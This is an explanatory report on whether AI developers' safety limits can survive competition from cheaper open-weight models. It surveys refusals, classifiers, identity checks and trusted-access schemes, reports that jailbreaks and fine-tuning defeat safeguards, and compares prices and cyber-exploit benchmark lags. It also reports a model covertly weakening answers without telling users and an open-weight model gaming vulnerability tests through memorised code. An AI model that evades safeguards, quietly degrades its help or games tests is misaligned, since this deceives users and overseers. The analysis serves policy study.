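# Can safety limits on AI products survive competition from cheaper open-weight models?

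## What limits do AI companies set, and why do open weights threaten them?

Companies that sell access to advanced AI models restrict what their customers may do with them. A model may decline to explain how to culture a dangerous virus, a filter may block a question about hacking, and some abilities may require an identity check. A product limit is any such restriction that a developer imposes for safety reasons. Other developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run without these limits. Open-weight models trail the best restricted ones by months and cost far less. Companies may therefore be unable to afford to keep their product limits, and even if they do keep them, the limits may no longer prevent much harm.

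### Closed and open-weight models

An AI model of this kind is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and they determine how the model responds to what a user types. The developer of a closed model keeps the file to itself. Customers send requests to the developer's servers, or to a cloud company it has licensed, and get answers back. The Claude models of the American company Anthropic are closed, and so are most of the models of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

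The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples to change how it behaves. Björkegren (2026) notes in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that calling such models open source, as people often do, is loose usage because developers typically release the weights without the training data or the code that produced them.

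People can use an open-weight model in two ways. They can self-host it, which means running it on hardware they own or rent, so nobody else needs to see their requests. Or they can buy access from a host, a company that runs open-weight models on its own servers. To the customer, a host looks much like a closed developer. But several hosts can offer the same model, so a customer who dislikes one host's rules can switch to another and continue the same work.

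OpenAI published its first language model openly, released the second in stages because it feared people would use it for influence campaigns, and kept the weights of the third secret. Much of the industry also kept its weights secret until 2023, when Meta's Llama models started a wave of open releases. Mistral in France followed, as did Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Google and OpenAI now publish some open-weight models alongside their closed ones. The lag is how long open-weight models take to reach a level of capability after a closed model does. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI estimated the lag at about four months for general capability in May 2026, and at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October.

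### Six kinds of limit, and what each requires

Developers use six main kinds of product limit. Four work only if every request passes through servers that the developer or a contracted partner controls.

The broadest limit is the usage policy, the part of the contract that lists forbidden uses. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, customers may not use Claude to design weapons, break into computer systems without the owner's authorization, or track people without their consent. Other uses are allowed on conditions. A company that uses Claude to screen job applicants or turn down loans must have a qualified person review each recommendation and must tell the applicant that AI was involved. Anthropic has to enforce these terms by monitoring use and then warning offenders or slowing, suspending or ending their access, which it can do only if it can see their traffic and control their accounts.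 The developer of an open-weight model can attach the same terms to a download and might sue a violator it identified, but it can't see what people do with their copies or switch a copy off.

Developers train models to refuse certain requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the theft of login credentials as an example of what its models should refuse. A trained refusal is stored in the model's weights, so it works wherever the model runs, without relying on the developer's servers. To preserve it, the developer must control who can alter the weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, which accompanied an open-weight release, states that determined attackers could fine-tune the refusals away, and that OpenAI would have no means of adding new protections or revoking access.

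Attackers cannot access a closed model's weights, so they have to trick the model with cleverly worded requests, called jailbreaks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. The developer of a closed model can study a successful jailbreak and change the model for all its customers at once, but it cannot change the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

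Since refusals are unreliable, developers add a classifier, a separate automatic filter that checks requests or answers and stops the risky ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company builds one. Staff write rules that separate permitted content from content to block, create training examples from the rules, and train a smaller AI system on the examples. They deliberately draw the boundary too wide, so that the classifier also blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin. Biology produces many false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard stops, because harmless and harmful work can look alike. For example, scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against.

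When a safety filter flags a request, the system can pass it to a less capable model instead of refusing. That model can still answer, but it offers less help to someone with bad intentions. Anthropic's Fable models use this fallback for most flagged requests. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the checks also cover files, search results and anything else the model takes in, so a user can trigger one without typing anything suspicious. These measures require the developer to control the path between the user and the model. Someone who self-hosts an open-weight model can run it without the filter, although a host could choose to install one.

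An identity check ties an account to a real person or organisation. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company asks for a government photo ID, and sometimes a live selfie, for certain capabilities. Organisations must also supply a business registration number. The check helps the developer keep banned customers out and decide whom to trust with more access, though it doesn't block any particular request. It works only if people must return to the developer each time they want to use the model, which they don't need to do once they have its weights. On 24 February 2023, Meta offered the weights of the first Llama to researchers and officials who applied for approval. By 3 March, as Björkegren recounts, someone had leaked them to the public.

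### How trusted access programmes work

Filters often can't determine a user's intent from the wording of a request. OpenAI gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to fix the flaws or an intruder who wants to exploit them. It therefore makes sense to consider who is asking. A trusted access programme does this by giving vetted users a model with fewer limits than the public gets.

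*Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the three tiers of Anthropic's scheme for security work. To follow them, it helps to know that an exploit is working code that uses a software flaw to break in, and a red team is a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points.

| Tier | Work it opens up | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
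| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Applicants verify their identity, describe their work and attest to their own security measures. Testing firms seeking Red Team Access also need evidence of their standing, such as a professional accreditation or public credit for reporting a flaw. The US government helps review every application for the top tier. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and election interference remain forbidden in all three tiers, even for approved members, and most members must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Members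 need separate approval to use their access on behalf of clients.

OpenAI launched its counterpart, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 and now runs it under the name Daybreak. It offers a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier, for organisations, that extends to advanced security assessments. Members who switch the setting on get fewer refusals on specified models, but the specialised model GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval. Individual members must sign in with a physical security key and, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, go through a government ID check. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Both companies have begun similar schemes for the life sciences.

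These programmes require more control than any other kind of limit, since the developer has to know who is asking, filter each person's requests differently and monitor what approved users do. The public and vetted users may still get the same model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* introduces Fable 5.1 for the public and Mythos 5.1 for vetted users, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. Even a licensed cloud can lack the necessary controls. Amazon's Bedrock service did not support the human review of automated safety flags that the Cyber Verification Program requires by default, so in October Anthropic restricted the programme there to a narrow group of customers.

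The strictest limit is to withhold a model from general release. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview largely because it was skilled at writing exploits (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*). Withholding works as long as the developer keeps the weights secret and nobody else builds an equally capable model. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models of the same level would be widely available within six to twelve months.

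Rivals can also catch up sooner through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Any developer that sells access to its model is exposed to this, and can make the copying harder but can't prevent it.

### Safety or business?

Some restrictions in a usage policy have little to do with safety. Anthropic's bans on unauthorized resale and evading payment, for example, mainly protect its income. The ban on distillation is harder to classify. It plainly shields an expensive investment from competitors, but Anthropic also argues, reasonably, that whoever copies a model's abilities can release them without adequate safeguards.

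The sharpest dispute so far was over a limit on AI research. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately weakened the model's answers to some requests about building frontier AI systems, without telling users. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company justified this as a way to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, replied that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was still allowing itself to use its top model for the same research. Anthropic apologised and made the limit visible but did not remove it.

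Outsiders can't determine the motive, and there may have been more than one. But the effect of competition depends less on why a company adopted a limit than on whether the limit helps its business. Anthropic would have a commercial reason to keep a ban on distillation even if it cared nothing for safety. If, under competitive pressure, it kept a filter that turns away paying biologists, that would be much better evidence that safety limits can last.

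### Two ways for a limit to fail

A safety limit fails commercially when a company loosens or drops it because customers are leaving. Suppose a firm that makes laboratory software pays for a closed model whose filter keeps blocking harmless questions from the firm's chemists. The firm switches to a host that sells an open-weight model without the filter for a fifth of the price. After several other customers do the same, the closed model's developer turns the filter off.

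A limit fails to protect people when the company enforces it but the restricted use continues elsewhere. If a closed model refuses to write a thousand letters in a bank's name, a swindler can download an open-weight model from which someone has already removed the refusals, and send the letters that evening. The company has upheld its policy, but the people who receive the letters are no safer.

Different people decide the outcome in the two cases. Commercial failure depends on ordinary customers, most of whom never ask for anything forbidden. Relevant facts about them include their price elasticity, which is the percentage change in the quantity they buy when the price changes by one per cent, and their switching cost, which is whatever they spend or lose in moving from one model to another. A developer that is losing these customers can cut prices, reduce false positives or build a better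 model.

Protective failure depends on the much smaller group that the limit is meant to stop. It is measured by displacement, the share of blocked use that moves to another model instead of stopping. If a developer blocks 100 attempts at fraud and 80 of them continue on another model, displacement is 80 per cent. The limit has then prevented 20 attempts, plus any of the 80 that fail because the other model is worse. A related measure, marginal risk, is the risk that a model adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. The closer an unrestricted substitute comes to matching the restricted model, the less marginal risk the limit can remove. No single company can do much about this, because the substitute belongs to someone else.

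How long a limit is meant to hold also matters. When OpenAI launched its access programme, it wrote that many models with strong cyber abilities, including open-weight ones, would soon be broadly available. By October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described a "defender's window", a limited period for strengthening protections before such abilities spread. If the purpose is to give defenders a head start, a limit on writing exploits that holds for seven months may have achieved that, provided that they used the time to repair their software. That reasoning applies much less to fraud or stalking, where there is no list of flaws to repair and the limit would have to hold indefinitely.

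## How much cheaper are open-weight models?

A customer annoyed by a filter has more reason to leave if the alternative costs less. Open-weight models usually cost less per unit of text than closed models of similar ability, about 90 per cent less by the best-known estimate. But the saving on a finished piece of work can be much smaller, and between some pairs of models in late 2026 there is none.

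Developers and hosts charge business customers by the token, a fragment of text that averages three or four characters in English. They quote separate prices per million tokens for input (everything the model reads) and output (what it writes), and output usually costs more.

### The 90 per cent estimate

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses the prices of several hundred models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to almost any commercial model through one account. It also uses records from Microsoft's Azure cloud, mainly to check how firms use models. A 2026 version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, uses only OpenRouter data and reports the same price gap of about 90 per cent.

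A plain comparison of average prices would mislead, because closed models tend to be more capable and capable models cost more. To hold ability constant, the economists used the Intelligence Index, a score that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from eight benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, science and coding. They then fitted an equation to 152 models:

ln(input price) = a + b × (Intelligence Index) + c × (open) + other traits

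Here "open" is 1 for an open-weight model and 0 for a closed one, and the other traits include the model's age and how much text it can take in at once. Since the equation predicts the logarithm of the price, an open-weight model costs e^c times as much as a closed model that matches it on the other traits. The estimate of c was about −2, and e^−2 is about 0.13, so the open-weight model is about 87 per cent cheaper. Other versions of the equation give between 85 and 91 per cent. The standard error on the −2 estimate implies a wider 95 per cent interval, from about 67 to 94 per cent.

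The version that gives 87 per cent also controls for who made the model, so it compares open-weight and closed models from the same developer. The gap therefore can't simply reflect low-priced developers choosing to publish their weights, but the estimate depends on the few developers that offer both kinds. Each model counts once in the equation, however few people use it, and about half the models on OpenRouter have no index score. As Demirer and colleagues acknowledge, the index may also miss abilities that customers pay for, in which case some of the gap is a difference in quality.

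In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) weighted prices by use and found that open-weight models were 84 per cent cheaper than closed ones, which cost about six times as much. Extrapolating from data on just under 1 per cent of the market, they estimated that customers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching from closed models to open-weight ones that were both cheaper and better on benchmarks. The two studies also support each other less than they seem to, since both take their prices from OpenRouter.

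### Why some comparisons find a much smaller gap

In July 2026 the investor Tunguz (2026) compared the prices of leading open-weight models with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, assuming nine input tokens for every output token. The median open-weight model was about 15 per cent cheaper, and the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was about 90 per cent cheaper.

The estimates differ mostly because they cover different models. Demirer and colleagues averaged over models of every level, many of them small and far from the frontier. Tunguz compared only the strongest open-weight models with a single closed model, which was no longer OpenAI's newest, and did not adjust for ability. The strongest open-weight models had also become more expensive. *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026), by the billing company Solvimon, lists Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched in April, at $0.95 for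 input and $4 for output. Its much larger successor, Kimi K3, arrived in July at $3 and $15.

The price gap depends just as much on which closed model is used for the comparison. OpenAI's two current flagships differ fourfold in price, and its cheap models cost far less than either. In September, Gergely reproduced a chart of typical costs for an AI agent's run in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. In that chart, Anthropic's Opus 5 cost about 100 times as much as DeepSeek, while GPT-5.6 Luna, also a closed model, cost about as little as DeepSeek. A customer who only wants a smaller bill may therefore not need to switch to an open-weight model.

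The price gap is wide for some of the customers whom safety limits affect most. GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's model for approved security professionals, costs $20 for input and $100 for output, twice as much as GPT-6 Astra and nearly seven times as much as Kimi K3.

### From price per token to cost per task

Models differ in how many tokens they need to finish a task, so models with similar prices per token can cost different amounts to use. Kimi K3 reasons at length before every answer. Solvimon reports that when Artificial Analysis tested K3 at launch, comparable tasks cost 50 to 70 per cent more on it than on GPT-5.6, although the prices per token were similar. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries.

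Caching also affects the price. A provider can store input it has already processed and charge much less to reuse it, which matters particularly for agents because they reread the same material at each step of a job.

Suppose an agent fixing a fault in a company's software reads 2 million tokens, 1.8 million of them repeats, and writes 50,000. The table uses list prices from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Pricing Explained* and DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. It excludes the surcharge that some providers add for storing input, which is at least a quarter of the input price at OpenAI.

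| Model | Weights | New input, per million | Repeated input, per million | Output, per million | Task without caching | Task with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | $18.00 | $3.96 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Closed | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $4.50 | $1.08 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 | $6.75 | $1.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off-peak | Open | $0.66 | $0.022 | $1.98 | $1.42 | $0.27 |

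With caching, DeepSeek V4 Pro is 93 per cent cheaper than Fable 5.2 and 75 per cent cheaper than GPT-6.2 Sol. Kimi K3 is 52 per cent cheaper than Fable but 75 per cent more expensive than Sol. DeepSeek doubles its prices at peak times, but American customers mostly avoid the higher prices because peak times fall within the Chinese working day.

The table uses the same token count for every model, but actual counts probably differ. Recent Claude models break the same text into roughly 30 per cent more tokens, according to Solvimon, and that alone would raise Fable's cost with caching to about $5.15.

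It also assumes that each model succeeds at the first attempt. If attempts are independent, the average cost of a success is the cost of making and checking one attempt, divided by the chance that it succeeds. Suppose, using invented rates, that Fable succeeds 90 per cent of the time and DeepSeek 50 per cent. If software can check the result for free, a success costs $4.40 with Fable and $0.54 with DeepSeek. If an engineer paid $60 an hour spends five minutes on each check, a success costs $9.96 with Fable and $10.54 with DeepSeek. Low token prices therefore matter most where mistakes are rare or easy to catch.

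Companies that have measured their own costs report large but uneven savings. Gergely writes that a code review at Uber costs $0.30 with the most expensive open-weight model, against $0.50 to $2.50 with closed models. AT&T cut the cost of some advanced tasks by up to 56 per cent, with a 2 per cent fall in quality, after it began routing work among different models. Pinterest's chief executive said that its open models cost less than 8 per cent as much per transaction as comparable closed ones. These figures probably overstate what a typical company would save, because companies have more reason to publicise successful switches than failed ones.

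Pinterest also retrains open models on its own data within its own cloud systems, which few customers could easily copy. The weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), about fifty times the memory of a good laptop. The Dell edition of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card pairs the model with a server built on Nvidia's B300 chips. A company that self-hosts pays for such a machine even when it is idle, and it needs staff to keep the system running. Self-hosting can save money for a firm with a large, steady flow of requests, but a small firm will usually do better with a host, which spreads the same costs over many customers.

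### Why are open-weight models cheap?

Companies that sell the same model have to compete for customers. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies running models on OpenRouter in November 2024 and 90 by December 2025, with most of the newcomers serving open-weight models. Fourteen open-weight models had at least ten sellers each, while most closed models had only one. Prices also changed more often for open-weight models, in 10.5 per cent of weeks compared with 0.9 per cent for closed models, weighted by use.

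These hosts don't have to recover the cost of training. Nagle and Yue explain that a closed developer charges customers for both the model and the computing, while a host can charge for the computing alone. If the developer of an open-weight model can't recover its training costs from hosts, it has to find the money elsewhere.

Efficient design probably also helps. Kimi K3 is divided into 896 specialised parts, called experts, and uses only 16 of them at a time, so each answer takes far less computing than the model's size suggests. Moonshot claims that its new architecture delivers 2.5 times as much intelligence per unit of computing (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, 2026). The investor Minevich argues in *The AI 'death zone' is here* (2026) that American export controls pushed Chinese developers towards efficient design by denying them the largest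 clusters of chips. Leading Chinese models may cost only about a tenth as much to train as their rivals, according to Li in *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (2026). But cheap training doesn't directly lower a host's costs, and closed developers are also becoming more efficient, so efficiency is a better explanation for the general fall in prices than for the lower price of open-weight models.

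Chinese developers may also be selling below cost. A November 2026 report by the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party concludes that leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. The committees have a reason to stress this because they want to reduce American reliance on these models, but reporting on the Chinese market fits their account. Jiang (2026) reported in *AI for less* that companies there were offering discounts to win market share, and Minevich notes that Xiaomi cut some prices by as much as 99 per cent in May.

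I don't think subsidies can be the main explanation, however.

Hosts outside China buy their own chips and electricity, so subsidies to Chinese developers don't lower those costs. Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model from France, costs $0.70 for input and $2.10 for output, almost the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro off-peak. Subsidies probably matter more for whether Chinese developers can afford to keep training new models and giving them away.

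### Will the gap last?

Closed developers have already narrowed the price gap. On 30 July 2026, two weeks after Kimi K3 appeared, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent and the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 per cent. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) credits the cuts to more efficient operation. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points to pressure from cheaper Chinese models. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) does too, and adds that Anthropic abandoned a planned price rise for Sonnet 5. Both explanations may be right, because efficiency lets a company afford a price cut and competition gives it a reason to pass the savings on.

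The cuts then spread to stronger models. Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, kept its price in July, but *Sol now costs over 20% less* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, records a promotional cut in August from $5 to $4 for input and from $30 to $20 for output. Its successor, GPT-6 Sol, launched at $2 and $10. In October Moonshot set the same prices for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it promised to publish by early November. A closed developer that can match its rivals on price has less need to win customers back by loosening its filters, although it also earns less on each request.

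Closed developers still charge a large premium for their most capable models. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50, well above the Sol line, and even after recent price cuts, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra each cost $8 and $40. They can probably keep charging this much as long as no open-weight model does the same work.

Some open-weight developers have begun to charge more. In August, Minevich gave DeepSeek V4 Flash's input price as $0.14. DeepSeek now lists it at $0.22 off-peak and $0.44 at peak times. Moonshot has also tightened its licence. The Kimi K2 licence required very large commercial users to display the model's name. Under the Kimi K3 licence, a company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months, counting its affiliates, must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

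That clause could weaken the competition that keeps prices down, because Moonshot can now ask large hosts for a share of their income. On the day Moonshot released the weights, seven hosts offered K3 on OpenRouter, and Willison found that most charged exactly what Moonshot did. First-day prices are weak evidence of where prices will settle. The Chinese government could restrict supply further. The House committees cite reports that it has considered limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

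None of this would make existing models expensive again. Moonshot plans to stop serving its K2 models by the end of December 2026, but other hosts can keep running the published weights for as long as customers want them. If Chinese developers ran out of money or stopped publishing, customers would keep today's cheap models but wait longer for better ones. The first harm would be a growing gap in capability between open-weight and closed models.

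## How far behind are open-weight models, and how much less do they refuse?

In 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to ten months, depending on the skill and the test. They also refused much less. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its skill at building exploits, but that skill spread faster than the company had forecast. By the end of August anyone could download a model that came close to Mythos Preview at this.

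### How researchers compute a lag

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure the lag on a given day, it takes the highest-scoring open-weight model so far and counts back to the last day when no model, open or closed, had scored higher. It then averages the lag over every day in the period.

Kimi K2.6, for example, launched on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so comparing the scores directly puts K2.6 at least five months behind at launch. But the scores are imprecise, and Epoch AI's range for K2.6, 148 to 159, includes the score of GPT-5.5, which came out three days later.

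Because of this uncertainty, Epoch AI uses a lenient rule. It recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. By this rule, the average lag from January to late May 2026 was four months. The lag rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright. The four-month figure therefore means that open-weight models were not clearly worse than the best models of four months earlier, which is a weaker claim than that they matched them.

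The gap can also be measured in score. Epoch AI put the average gap at 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The same lag in months means a larger gap in score when closed models improve faster. A four-month lag equals 8 points if closed models gain two points a month, and 16 if they gain four.

An open-weight model can be only a few months behind and still be far less capable than the best closed model, if a closed model has recently made a sudden jump. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, examined GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. But the closed model Mythos Preview had come out in between, and it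 scored 57 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, while GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent.

No open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview by June, so nobody could have calculated then how long it would take. A lag measures how long ago closed models were as capable as open-weight models are now. Using it to forecast how long open-weight models will take to catch up with the next advance assumes that advance will be as easy to copy as the last.

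### Why the estimates disagree

| Test | Open-weight models or period covered | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| General index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| General index | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Nine public benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 4 to 6 |
| Eight private benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 8 to 10 |
| US government tests, overall ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| US government tests, cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
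| British government tests, cyber | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| British government tests, cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The rise from three months to four on the general index is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because Epoch AI averaged the earlier figure over almost three years and the later one over five months.

The difference between public and private benchmarks matters more. For each of the 17 benchmarks in the table, the lag is the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model doing the same. The lag was about twice as long on private benchmarks, whose owners keep the questions secret, as on public ones, whose questions anyone can read. Developers of open-weight models have probably trained more heavily on material that resembles the public tests, or failed to remove the test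 questions from their training data.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this explanation. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of repairing software, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent, against 81 for GPT-5.5 and 87 for Opus 4.8. On PortBench, an unpublished test of translating programs between programming languages, it scored 42 per cent, against 78 for GPT-5.5 and 61 for Opus 4.8. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. GLM-5.2 may have trailed further on PortBench partly because the two tests involve different work.

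Private tests can also make open-weight models look worse than they are. To keep their questions secret, testers often use other hosts instead of Chinese developers' own servers, and a misconfigured host can degrade a model's answers. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores. So the longer lags on private tests are probably the better guide to how the models perform on unfamiliar work.

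In cyber tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, open-weight models were further behind closed models on a long task than on short ones. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. The long task was an attack on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the network it did worse than a closed model released seven months before it.

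The institute regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. The results suggest that open-weight models lag further on long jobs, where a model must keep to a plan and recover from its mistakes. The same tests provide a rare comparison of prices at equal ability. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

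The institute had measured a cyber lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so by its figures, the gap narrowed. By October 2026 the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry put it six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index. Barry used a different method and different tests, so this result doesn't show that the gap had widened again.

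All these figures leave out closed developers' unreleased models. Epoch AI can't score a model without enough public test results, and it acknowledges that leading companies hold back some of their best models for safety or commercial reasons. The true technical lead is therefore longer than the published lag. The published lag is still the relevant one for customers choosing between products, because they can't buy unreleased models. The extra lead helps people preparing defences only if the developer warns them or gives them access.

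### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it to selected defenders instead of the public because of its ability to exploit software flaws. ExploitBench measures this ability using 41 flaws, all now repaired, in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the repair, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. Its score is the share of 16 steps it completes, from triggering the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, which means making the program run any code the attacker chooses. Cheng and colleagues found that Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so on any of the flaws with the standard test software.

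In July Kimi K3 was still well short of this. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench and achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, whereas the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20. In The Last Ones it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network has no active defenders and a planted route through it, so this result shows only that the model could take over a small, poorly defended network once someone had given it access.

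Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights two weeks later. The company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's score. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

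| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21% | US government |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | UK and US governments |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54% | Z.ai |
| Mythos Preview | Closed | 57% | US government |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 77% | Z.ai |
| Fable 5 | Closed | 78% | Z.ai |

The scores in the table are only roughly comparable because the testers used different software and scoring rules. Z.ai, for instance, credited a model with everything it achieved across three revisions of a task. Z.ai's score for GLM-5.2 was three points higher than CAISI's.

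On 29 September, Anthropic published its own comparison, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which concluded that models with abilities similar to those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), a Spanish-language article on the dispute that followed, reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference could easily be due to chance.

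On this evidence, the skill that Anthropic withheld in April was available for download less than five months later. Cheng and colleagues had forecast a wait of six to twelve months, but it came about three months after their forecast.

Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, because it sells closed models and has argued that withholding Mythos Preview gives defenders a head start. But Z.ai's own score supports the conclusion, and Fasano and colleagues also cite a 17 September CAISI assessment that ranks GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

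Other results suggest that GLM-5.3 had not caught up in general. On ExploitGym, a larger test that uses flaws in many programs, Z.ai reports 105 successes in two hours for GLM-5.3, while Cheng and colleagues reported 157 for Mythos Preview in the same time. The two teams used slightly different sets of tasks, and Z.ai adjusted its time limit for the model's speed, but those differences probably don't explain a gap of a third. If we count Barry's six to seven months back from GLM-5.3's launch, we reach January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared.

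The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each with several interdependent stages. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model completed three of them at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but the firm had first seen similar progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, which is eight months older.

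Irregular also planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had used its memory of the original code, which would help much less with a program it had never seen. Closed models do this too, so the finding casts doubt on vulnerability tests in general as well as on GLM-5.3's results.

These findings are compatible if GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at one skill but stayed behind at others. Epoch AI distinguishes finding a flaw from building an exploit for it, and planning an attack across a whole network is a third skill. GLM-5.3 narrowly beat newer closed models on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, scoring 84.5 per cent against 83.8 for Fable 5. Coming close at one skill may be enough to create a safety risk, because an intruder who can already find a way into a network may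 need help only with the exploit.

### Is the lag similar in biology?

Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate of the lag for dangerous biological skills. The closest finding comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks. It judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relies on TechCrunch's reporting.

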